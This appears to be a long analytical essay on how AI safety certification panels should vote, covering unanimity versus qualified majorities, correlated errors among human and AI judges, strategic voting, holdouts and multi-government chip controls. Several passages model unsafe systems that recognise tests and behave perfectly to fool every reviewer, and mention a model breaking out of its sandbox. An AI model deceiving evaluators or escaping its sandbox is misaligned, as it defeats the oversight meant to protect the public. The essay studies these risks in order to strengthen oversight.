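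Reviewers also differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability should weight each member's vote by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that member's probability of being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate this with a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the two best members alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

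That formula assumes that the options are equally likely and equally bad to get wrong. Otherwise, Shapley and Grofman note, the group should require a special majority of the weighted votes. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* considers the decision-maker's preferences and biases as well as the advisers' competence, and sets out when a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a qualified majority is best.

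One reviewer's ability to see dangers that the others can't is a reason to give her a veto on the matters she knows about, but not to give one to everyone on the panel. If four software engineers approve dangerous and harmless biology answers equally often, their votes don't change the odds that an answer is safe, so the ideal rule ignores them on that subject and lets the biological weapons specialist decide. A unanimity rule lets her block an answer, but it also lets each engineer block one. If each engineer independently objects to 10% of answers for no good reason, together they block 34% of all answers, safe or unsafe.

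### A danger that fools everyone

Independence is the weakest of the three assumptions, because the reviewers may read the same test report, trust the same tools and have learned the same methods. Now suppose that 5% of unsafe systems fool every reviewer, perhaps because they recognise each test and behave perfectly throughout, and that the other 95% are as before.

Under unanimity, the panel's false-approval rate rises from 0.02% to 5.02%, almost entirely because all seven reviewers now miss the same 5% of unsafe systems. Each reviewer also misses slightly more dangers overall, 33.5% instead of 30%, but this explains almost none of the increase. Seven independent reviewers who each missed 33.5% would all miss the same danger only 0.05% of the time.

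A 6-of-7 rule now certifies 5.4% of unsafe systems, against 5.0% under unanimity, and refuses 15% of safe ones instead of 52%. Requiring the seventh vote adds almost no safety, since most unsafe systems that get past six reviewers would get past any number.

A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence if some unsafe systems can fool the whole panel. Seven approvals then multiply the odds that a system is safe by only about 9.5, while six approvals and one objection multiply them by about 110. If each of the seven members raises a false alarm on 10% of safe systems, more than half of safe systems will draw at least one objection. A system that fools everyone draws none, so a single objection rules out that possibility.

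With a blind spot of this kind, unanimity is not the best choice at any cost ratio. A 6-of-7 rule does better if R is below about 110, and refusing every system does better if R is above 9.5. The blind spot needn't be as large as 5%, because at least one of these options beats unanimity at every cost ratio once more than about 0.44% of unsafe systems, or one in 230, fool the whole panel.

The reversal depends on what "fools everyone" means. The calculation above assumes that a deceptive system wins every vote, which makes it look better than a safe system. If it instead looks exactly like a safe system, reviewers object to it 10% of the time, for the same mistaken reasons they object to safe ones. Unanimity is then the stronger signal again, but only slightly.

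| Votes | No blind spot | 5% of unsafe systems win every vote | 5% of unsafe systems look just like safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 approve | × 2,187 | × 9.5 | × 19.8 |
| 6 approve, 1 objects | × 104 | × 110 | × 16.9 |
| 5 approve, 2 object | × 5.0 | × 5.2 | × 4.1 |

*Change in the odds that the system is safe.*

The middle column fits a model that behaves well because it is being tested, or a panel whose members approve because they are under the same pressure. The last column fits an unintentional gap in the tests. In both cases, unanimity loses most of its value. One unsafe system in 20 gets past every reviewer, so unanimous approval can't improve the odds that a system is safe by more than a factor of 20, however many reviewers there are. Only a new kind of test that shrinks this blind spot can raise that limit.

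*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies the same effect outside AI. Its simplest example is a Roman pot found in Britain, made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five in a row, each further one lowers the probability back toward 50%, because such a long run suggests that the pot came from a workshop that added the element.

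The second example is an identity parade, with error rates taken from experiments. Witnesses fail to pick out a guilty suspect 48% of the time and pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If 1% of parades are biased, by accident or design, so that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt, confidence in guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If one parade in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

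The closest parallel to a certification panel is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases before 23 judges. Conviction required a majority of at least two, but a defendant whom all 23 condemned went free. Gunn and colleagues found that this rule was statistically sound under plausible assumptions. They concluded that when a hidden failure could produce agreement, a decision threshold needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. They acknowledge that their estimates are only approximate, because judges who talk to one another don't vote independently and because they chose the failure rate for a biased trial arbitrarily.

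If the test can still distinguish slightly between safe and unsafe systems despite a hidden failure, confidence falls at first as unanimous results accumulate, but rises again once there are enough of them. Few panels would have enough reviewers to reach that point.

Companies should not copy the Sanhedrin literally by rejecting any release that every reviewer approves, since one member could cast a token objection to get the release through. The Talmud's reason for the rule is more useful. The court had to postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding points for the defence, and a unanimous guilty vote ended that search early. A certification panel could likewise treat a unanimous first vote as a reason to check whether the votes had a common cause, for instance by testing whether the same reviewers would notice a deliberately planted flaw.

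### Measured correlations among AI judges

Researchers have measured shared mistakes most precisely in AI models that grade other AI output, where they can check thousands of verdicts against known answers. Such grading already contributes to safety evidence, including the automated audits on which Leike based his optimism. The usual measure of shared mistakes is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The n judges count as n votes if ρ is zero and as one vote if ρ is one.

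*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 short reasoning problems from each of three collections. In the main collection, each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could not raise this figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges and 71.8% for the best single model.

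All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against 0.02% expected from independent errors. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Agreement was therefore still a good sign, though a far weaker one than if errors had been independent. Kohli's data don't show the reversal in the blind-spot example.

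Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors. Choosing models from different developers hardly lowered it, since the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Human labellers did better, with every ten votes worth four to six independent ones, assuming the labellers were interchangeable. But they were labelling short sentences, and safety reviewers who have worked through the same file from the same company may share more errors.

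The companies' newest models are more accurate, and the evidence so far is that this makes the problem worse. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. They made ten judges by giving five smaller, openly available models two kinds of instructions each. These judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

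On 300 pairs from a collection about the safety of answers, the same three models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Adding weaker judges helped there. A mixed panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was equivalent to about 3.1 independent votes, and its majority was right 71% of the time, against 68% for the three leading models alone. On the other collection, the three leading models were right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%, so a more diverse panel is not always more accurate.

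Hossain and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the average correlation alone. When they arranged the data so that a vulnerable group of judges failed together, the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel therefore looked more independent, although its majority decisions had become less reliable. They warn that the effective number describes lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

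*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found a similar result. Its 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new set of instructions. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) confirms that approval thresholds should be stricter when false acceptances do more harm. But if the judges' errors correlate more strongly on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that the judges share an error on a bad item, which makes it weaker evidence of quality. The paper's simplest model assumes that each judge is right 80% of the time. At the correlations the paper measured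 between openly available AI models from different families, a majority vote with unlimited judges would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single judge, reducing a 20% error rate to between 4% and 18%.

None of these tasks resembles certifying an AI system, and nobody can measure how correlated a human safety panel's misses are until many certified systems have proved safe or unsafe. But the studies make it hard to defend the calculation that assumes independent errors, which gives one false approval in 4,600. If seven reviewers always made the same errors, the panel would perform like a single reviewer, with a 30% false approval rate and a 10% false refusal rate. Real panels presumably fall between these extremes, so a unanimity rule would stop fewer unsafe systems, and block fewer safe ones, than the first table implies.

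### When anyone credible may object

An open veto has the opposite weakness, because it can block too many safe systems. Suppose that any of 50 credible experts can block a release and that each wrongly objects to a safe system 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of them would then block a safe system 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Even 22 such experts would block about nine safe systems in ten. To keep false refusals down to 10% with 50 experts, each could wrongly object to only about one safe system in 475. Requiring experts to give reasons might filter out some of these objections. Experts who read one another's work would also tend to object to the same systems, which would lower the 99.5% figure, but with so many experts it could fall a long way and still be too high.

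Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects everyone. The twentieth country needn't be selfish or biased. Each country makes an honest estimate of the net benefit with some random error, and the action goes ahead if the most optimistic country favours it. The more countries there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth.

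One model assumes that an action has a true value V and that each of N people estimates it as V plus an independent error. If F is the cumulative distribution of that error, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks a harmful action worthwhile is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, that chance is about 50% with four people.

The same thing happens in reverse when one person can prevent a joint action, as in a veto panel, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and describe the two cases as formally equivalent. In their example from Norse myth, the underworld would release the god Baldr only if everything in the world wept for him, and he stayed there because one giantess would not. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent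 members can veto a resolution.

This version improves on the flat 10% because the chance of a false alarm now depends on how clearly a system deserves approval. The table gives the chance that at least one reviewer blocks a worthwhile release. It assumes the same bell-shaped errors and measures the release's value in standard deviations of a single reviewer's error.

| True value of the release | 7 people can block | 50 people can block |
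|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 1% | 6.5% |

An open veto therefore mainly hurts systems whose safety case is sound but not overwhelming. Better evidence would reduce each reviewer's error and so move a system down the table without any change to the rule.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They give three ways to do this. First, the group can share its data and reasoning before anyone decides. Failing that, each person can adjust for the circumstances in which their choice matters. A potential blocker would ask what to believe if everyone else were in favour and she were the most pessimistic, and would block only if she still thought the action harmful. Third, each person can keep their own beliefs but defer in action to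 an existing law or institution, a majority vote, or their best guess at how such a vote would go. They note that letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, though nobody would accept that rule. In their five-person model, majority voting did nearly as well as someone who knew the true value.

For a safety panel, sharing evidence is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. OpenAI's dissent report, which the training team must answer before any leader votes, is one way to do this. Deferring to the majority is much riskier. In the seven-reviewer example, a simple majority passes 12.6% of unsafe systems, and the model in which majority voting did so well has independent, bell-shaped errors. If a release offers modest gains and a small chance of an enormous loss, the group's median estimate can be favourable when the average is not. A reviewer may also disagree because she has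 seen something the others lack the training to understand, not just because of random error, and asking her to conform would lose what she knows.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own principle that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote which included outsiders might have backed Ellsberg. But they concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasises. They also allow that their principle would make matters worse in a group that already leans against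 independent action, so whether it suits an AI company depends on which way the company leans. At OpenAI, the two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest that too much blocking wasn't the problem.

The unilateralist's curse in its original form is a reason for strict rules inside each company. If five companies could each build the same dangerous system, the world is exposed as soon as one of their panels approves it. Suppose each panel has seven independent reviewers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly approving the system. The chance that at least one panel approves is 49% under simple majority, 14% under a 5-of-7 rule, 2% under a 6-of-7 rule and 0.1% under unanimity. A single national panel could use a lower threshold, because the most optimistic of five panels would no longer decide for everyone. If all the reviewers missed the same danger, the system would be approved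 under any of these rules.

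## Do reviewers still vote as they judge when one objection is enough?

The error rates calculated so far assume that a reviewer who doubts a system votes against it. Under a unanimity rule she may have a good reason not to, even if she only wants the panel to reach the right decision. Her vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome, only if everyone else approves, because any other objection would block the system anyway. She should therefore vote as if all the others had approved, and if several competent colleagues have approved, her own doubt is probably mistaken.

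### Why a doubter might approve

Suppose each of seven reviewers forms a judgement that is right 80% of the time, and that the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone looks. Each reviewer wants to approve only if the chance that it is safe is at least 90%. One of them concludes that it is unsafe, which on its own leaves a 20% chance that it is safe. She can then reason as follows:

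1. Her vote matters only if the other six approve.
2. If they vote as they judge, each approval multiplies the odds that the system is safe by four (80% against 20%), so six approvals multiply them by 4,096.
3. Her own doubt divides the odds by four, which leaves 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.
4. That is well above 90%, so she should approve.

The other reviewers can work this out too. If every doubter approved, every system would pass and an approval would contain no information. She would then be back at 20% and should object. In the stable outcome, doubters approve some of the time.

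Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, calculated how often jurors would vote against their own judgment when conviction must be unanimous. Conviction in their model corresponds to approval here, since each needs every vote. A guilty defendant therefore corresponds to a safe system, an innocent defendant to an unsafe one, and a wrongful conviction to a false approval.

Each of *n* jurors receives a private signal about the defendant that is right with probability *p*, and wants to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds *q*. The jurors vote at the same time, without talking, and one vote against conviction acquits. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a pattern of voting that all the jurors follow and that none of them could improve on by departing from it alone. In that equilibrium, jurors whose signal indicates guilt always vote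 to convict. Those whose signal indicates innocence vote to convict with probability

σ = (pX − (1 − p)) / (p − (1 − p)X), where X = [(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(1/(n − 1)).

The formula gives zero or a negative number when jurors have no reason to vote against their signal. With seven reviewers, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9, X is 0.55 and σ is 0.35, so a doubter approves about 35% of the time. Each approval now multiplies the odds by only 1/X, or about 1.8, because some approvals come from people with doubts. Six approvals multiply the odds by 36, and the doubter's own signal divides them by four. The resulting odds of 9 to 1 exactly meet her 90% standard, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

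The same method gives the results for other thresholds.

| Rule | Doubters who approve | Unsafe systems certified | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes as they judge | 0% | 0.001% | 79% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 35% | 0.6% | 62% |
| Six of seven, equilibrium | 13% | 0.4% | 35% |
| Five of seven, equilibrium | 0% | 0.5% | 15% |

Once reviewers reason this way, false approvals under unanimity rise about 450-fold, and unanimity makes more errors of both kinds than a 5-of-7 rule does. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that this problem extends beyond one example, and that many other rules, including simple majority, can produce far fewer errors of both kinds. In the earlier seven-reviewer example (30% misses, 10% false alarms), a 90% standard would lead doubters to approve 23% of the time. The panel would then certify 0.5% of unsafe systems, up from 0.02%, and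 refuse 43% of safe ones, down from 52%.

Adding reviewers doesn't help under unanimity. As a panel grows, doubters approve more often, and the false-approval rate settles at [(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(p/(2p − 1)) instead of falling to zero. In the 80% example this limit is 0.8%, above the 0.6% for seven reviewers, and false refusals climb towards 70%. If approval instead requires a fixed share of votes below 100%, both error rates shrink towards zero as the panel grows.

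These results depend on the strong assumptions that all reviewers are equally accurate, make independent errors, know each other's standard and vote without talking to one another. They also treat all doubts as equally strong, whereas a real reviewer might have watched the model break out of its sandbox. If the other six vote as they judge, she should object whenever her evidence divides the odds that the model is safe by more than about 455. A log of the escape would do that but a vague unease would not, so reviewers have reason to withhold mostly weak doubts.

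### Reviewers who would have chosen a laxer rule

Under a 90% standard, a false approval is only nine times as bad as a false refusal, so the doubter in the example approves. With six approvals against her one doubt, the odds that the system is safe are 1,024 to 1, so she would object if she thought a false approval more than 1,024 times as bad. Above that same ratio, unanimity is a better rule than six of seven for a panel with these skills. The two thresholds also match in the seven-reviewer example, at about 104. Reviewers therefore vote against their own judgement only when the rule is stricter than the one they would have chosen.

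Reviewers who vote strategically improve the outcome by their own standard. In the 80% example, strategic voting raises false approvals slightly and prevents a sixth of all safe systems from being refused. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a false approval is nine times as bad as refusing a safe system, but not for anyone who thinks it is more than about 29 times as bad. A government that wanted extreme caution might impose unanimity on a panel of company employees who wanted ordinary caution, and the employees could quietly undo much of that extra caution without acting in bad faith.

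The advice that Bostrom and colleagues give potential blockers for avoiding the unilateralist's curse rests on much the same reasoning. It corrects excessive blocking but lets some dangerous systems through. Whether that is justified depends on the relative harm of the two errors and on whether the other reviewers' approvals deserve the weight a reviewer gives them.

Reviewers often won't vote as they judge. *When Consensus Acquits* criticises the standard theory for assuming that judges' signals are independent, which ignores the possibility that someone has captured the whole panel. In the seven-reviewer example, six approvals and one objection favoured safety by a factor of 104 if the reviewers' errors were independent, but by 17 if they shared a blind spot. A reviewer who started from even odds and wanted to be 95% sure should approve in the first case and object in the second, but she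 would usually not know which case she was in. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* discusses jurors who cannot put a firm probability on their evidence and so may cast votes that reveal nothing about it. Safety reviewers are in the same position when they cannot tell how often a test misses deception.

### If a split vote leads to another review

The model treats one vote against conviction as an acquittal, but in real criminal trials a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial, after which prosecutors can try the defendant again. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, revised and published in 2000) adds mistrials to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors vote as they judge. Under those conditions, unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule.

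The change matters because a doubter no longer has to choose between convicting the defendant and letting him go. In the 80% example, suppose that a panel must agree unanimously either to approve or to refuse, and that a split sends the system to seven new reviewers with fresh evidence. If all of them vote as they judge, the eventual verdict is wrong about once in 16,000 cases. A doubter whose six colleagues approve can join them, with a one-in-1,025 chance that the system is unsafe, or object and send the system to a new panel, which makes the eventual verdict more reliable. She should object if the delay does little harm. But only 21% of panels would be unanimous, so a verdict would take nearly five panels on average, and all that work could again tempt doubters to go along.

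Refusing certification resembles a mistrial in one respect, since the developer can usually improve the system and apply again. A reviewer who knows this has less reason to suppress her doubts. But the comparison fails if the second panel reads the same test reports, because it would repeat the first panel's mistakes. A developer could also resubmit an unchanged system until a panel approved it, unless a refusal stood until someone produced new evidence.

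### Talking before the vote

Coughlan also let jurors communicate before voting. If all seven reviewers report their judgements honestly, they can count the doubts before they vote. In the 80% example, the odds of safety are 64 to 1 with two doubts and 4 to 1 with three. Reviewers who share the 90% standard would therefore all approve with two doubts and all refuse with three, and none would have a reason to lie. They would certify the same systems as a 5-of-7 rule, with 0.5% false approvals and 15% false refusals, even though the formal rule required unanimity.

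This no longer holds if the reviewers' standards differ. Suppose that six reviewers have the 90% standard and the seventh, who is more cautious, wants 99%. If two reviewers report doubts, the chance that the system is safe is 98.5%, so the six would approve and she would block. If one of the six has a doubt and nobody else does, the panel approves whether he mentions it or not. If two or more others have doubts, the cautious reviewer blocks either way. Mentioning his doubt changes the outcome only when exactly one other reviewer has one, and then it leads to a refusal that he doesn't want. He therefore keeps quiet, and the cautious reviewer approves on incomplete information.

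A majority rule would remove his reason for silence, but it would give the cautious reviewer a reason to invent a doubt, because she could no longer block the system alone. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, describe this as Coughlan's impossibility result. In the classical jury model, members whose preferences conflict will not pool all their information and then vote on it sincerely. The result doesn't always hold in their own model, which also accounts for how consistent the members' pieces of information are.

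David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen (2006) argued in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that unanimity is especially bad for frank discussion. Under unanimity, full honesty is possible only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing, while majority rule can sometimes support it even when members are unsure of one another's preferences. Unanimity discourages honesty because a reviewer with a veto can stop a system alone. She never has to persuade anyone that it is dangerous, and telling the others about her doubts can only lead to refusals she would not have chosen. Feddersen had already said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". He also cautioned that the original jury model was not a claim about how people actually reason.

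In *Deliberative Voting* (2007), Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv reached a less worrying conclusion about rules short of unanimity. Once members can talk, all of these rules allow the same set of outcomes. Members can settle the matter in discussion and then all vote the same way, and no single member can change the result by defecting. Under unanimity, one member can block an agreed approval, so the equivalence fails. The argument relies on people voting with the group when their own vote makes no difference, which they may not do if they have to sign their votes.

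OpenAI's rules for training runs avoid part of this problem. Whoever writes the dissent report has no veto and can stop a run only by convincing a leader, so he gains nothing by concealing a doubt. The leaders may still have a reason to conceal theirs. If the head of research wants a run to go ahead and knows that the head of safety has a stricter standard, he may not tell her about a minor worry because she could stop the run over it.

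### Experiments on voting rules

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three or six people. Each group had to decide which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each member privately saw the colour of one ball drawn from the jar, which pointed to the right answer 70% of the time, and everyone earned more if the group decided correctly. One answer stood for conviction and required either a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the rule being tested. Some groups also took a non-binding poll before the real vote.

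Many people voted strategically. Under unanimity without a poll, members whose ball pointed to "innocent" voted to convict a little over a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula predicts 31% and 65%. But unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule did, contrary to their pessimistic conclusion.

Doubters in groups of six voted to convict less often than predicted, 48% of the time instead of 65%, which may explain much of this. The difference lowers the expected rate of wrongful convictions from 19% to between 6% and 7%, because a wrongful conviction needs all six votes and even a modest number of stubborn doubters prevents most of them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people sometimes vote against their own evidence, but not that they do so often enough to make unanimity the worse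 safeguard. A certification panel would probably include some reviewers who vote as they judge, and a few are enough to restore most of the protection.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that discussion changed the results more than the choice of voting rule did. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with common interests and in groups with conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different decisions, in the directions that theory predicts. When members could exchange messages, the differences between the rules shrank and decisions improved throughout. Members mostly shared what they knew openly, even though those with conflicting interests have reasons in theory to conceal it.

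That is encouraging for panels that discuss a case properly, but talking cost participants nothing. When later experiments made communication costly, the differences between voting rules returned, and people kept talking a lot only when everyone had to agree. Unanimity may therefore have an advantage for busy reviewers, because a majority with enough votes has little reason to spend more time on the minority's concerns.

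The participants in these experiments also knew how reliable their evidence was, and they could easily describe a ball truthfully in a sentence. A safety reviewer may have an impression, formed over weeks of reading a model's output, that is hard to put into words, and her employer may have a financial interest in the outcome. The experiments are better evidence that honest discussion helps than that reviewers in a company will be honest.

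### Relying on the other reviewers

A reviewer may also work less carefully because she trusts the others to catch what she misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because each guard leaves the work to the others and partly because an organisation that trusts its backups takes more risks. A reviewer who relies on the others this way doesn't look hard enough to form a doubt, whereas the voting argument requires her to have a doubt and hide it.

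In the seven-reviewer example, a careful reviewer catches 70% of dangers. Under unanimity, her catch changes the outcome only if the other six all miss the same danger, which happens with 0.07% of unsafe systems. If one system in twenty is unsafe, she prevents a false approval about once in 39,000 reviews. Under a simple majority, her catch would change the outcome far more often, because the other six would split three to three on 19% of unsafe systems. A reviewer who thought only about the outcome, and believed her colleagues were diligent, could reasonably conclude under unanimity that spending a week on the test results was not worthwhile.

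If they all concluded this, the panel would become much weaker. A panel of seven reviewers who each miss 60% of dangers would pass 2.8% of unsafe systems, about as many as a panel of three careful reviewers who each miss 30%, so the four extra reviewers would only make the approval look more thorough. If the developers also tested less because they expected seven reviewers to check their work, the overall result could be worse than with three.

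The voting rule determines what a lazy reviewer does by default. Under an individual veto, she can say nothing and the system passes. Under a unanimity rule, she has to open the file and sign an approval, but she may still not read it. A bare veto held by many people is probably the rule most weakened by reduced effort, because nobody can tell from silence whether a reviewer examined the system and was satisfied or never looked.

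Unanimity can also increase effort. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that decides at each stage whether to vote or collect more information. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. This committee gathers evidence together, so a doubter can insist on another test before anyone votes, whereas Sagan's guards each watch alone. A strict rule should therefore help a panel that orders its tests jointly, but if members each read the file separately, some will probably skim it.

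### What changes when reviewers sign and give reasons

Doubters on small panels are least likely to be swayed by the reasoning that their vote matters only if everyone else approves. Among OpenAI's three leaders, at the error rates of the seven-reviewer example, two approvals and one doubt would leave the odds of safety at only about 1.3 to 1, or 56%, so a doubter with any serious standard would object. The reasoning is strong when there are many reviewers and their approvals are good evidence of safety. An open veto has many reviewers, but the silence of those who don't object isn't good evidence, since most of them may never have studied the system.

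A signature also gives a reviewer a personal stake in her vote, whether or not that vote decides the outcome. If she approves a system that later causes harm, investigators will find her name on the approval, even if all her colleagues approved too. Economists who study committees model this stake as a reward or penalty attached to the vote itself, as when elected judges' voting records affect their chances of re-election. The stake makes her less willing to approve against her judgement. But it can also lead her to object to a safe system to protect herself, or to approve a dangerous one if her employer punishes objections more reliably than mistakes.

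Jury research suggests that it matters whether votes are visible. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, studied jurors who went along with a verdict they would not have reached on their own. According to *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post on their work, juries that took secret ballots were more likely to contain dissenters. The post's explanation is that a secret ballot spares a doubter from standing out and lets doubters discover one another, when each might otherwise have kept quiet for fear of being alone. Juries that chose secret ballots may have differed in other ways, and some may have chosen them because they already disagreed, so the finding doesn't prove that secrecy produces dissent.

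A certification panel can get some of the benefits of both private judgement and signed voting by doing one after the other. Each reviewer first privately records a judgement and reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The panel then reads all the records, discusses them and holds a signed vote. A reviewer will find it harder to hide a recorded doubt later, because the others have already read it, and a blank or careless record exposes a reviewer who did no work. A reviewer could still leave a doubt out of the record, as the reviewer with the 90% standard had reason to do.

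Reviews that circulate one file for successive signatures create the opposite conditions. The last of seven reviewers can see that the other six have approved instead of having to imagine it, and refusing means telling six colleagues that they missed something. If the first reviewer skimmed the file and the next five relied on the first, the last reviewer is weighing her doubt against one person's hurried reading.

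## How much power does a single holdout have, and how often does deadlock follow?

Under a unanimity rule, a single reviewer can block certification for any reason, even after every colleague has signed. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyzes what a group gains and loses by giving every member that power. It separates two costs that a person can expect from any method of making group decisions. External costs come from other people's actions that the person cannot control, as when a majority passes a measure that harms them. Decision-making costs come from taking part, and include the time spent arguing and bargaining.

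External costs shrink as a rule requires more people to agree. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock draw them as a curve that falls to zero when everyone must consent, because nobody willingly accepts a cost he can prevent others from imposing. Decision-making costs rise at the same time. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if these were the only costs, the most efficient rule would be to let one person decide everything. A sensible group therefore requires the number of votes that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Unanimity does this only if bad decisions do great harm or agreement is easy to reach.

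The curve reaches zero only for people who hold a vote. Seven reviewers may all consent to a release whose risks fall mainly on people who have no vote, so unanimity protects the public only to the extent that the reviewers share its interests.

### Doubters, bargainers and rivals

Reviewers can demand much more under unanimity because none of them can be replaced. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to a developer, and each of seven reviewers could ask for something in return for approving, such as a research grant or an unrelated favour. Under a 6-of-7 rule, the developer can turn down any one reviewer and rely on the other six. Under unanimity it needs all seven, so any division of the $100 million among the eight parties is possible. Each reviewer also gains by signing last, when the developer has settled with everyone else and needs only one more signature to get the full amount.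 The 6-of-7 rule removes this power unless two reviewers act together.

Spare votes also make it less likely that a reviewer with a private motive will decide the outcome. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of having such a motive, a panel of seven will include at least one such reviewer 30% of the time, but two or more only 4% of the time.

Holdouts can give the same reasons for refusing but differ in what would change their vote. A sincere doubter believes the system is dangerous, and a good test result may persuade her. A bargainer may think the system is safe but wants something else, and will sign once she gets it. A rival gains from the refusal itself, perhaps because she has shares in a competitor or answers to a government that is behind in AI. Test results won't change her vote, and a concession will only if it is worth more to her than the delay.

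Strict rules protect better against corrupt approvals than against corrupt refusals. If a seven-member panel must be unanimous, a developer has to bribe all seven members to get a dangerous system approved, but a competitor can block a system by bribing only one, and can choose whoever is cheapest. Under simple majority, each would need to bribe four.

### Chips that need several governments' signatures

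Governments could hold out against one another in the same ways, as a proposal for controlling AI chips shows. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describe AI chips that would each carry a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could prove what the chip had been doing and enforce rules, such as safety requirements for training runs. Aarne and Petrie expect that existing protections against tampering may not be good enough for use between states that distrust one another.

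In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a rule change takes effect only if every "approver" signs it. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, whose cryptographic keys the manufacturer would build into the chip. Any of them could veto a new rule, which makes it hard for one group to use the system for its own political ends. Aarne and Petrie concede that the most risk-tolerant approver would then set the limit for everyone. Unanimity makes a release panel stricter, but it makes this system laxer, because the signatures add restrictions and the old rules stay in force without them.

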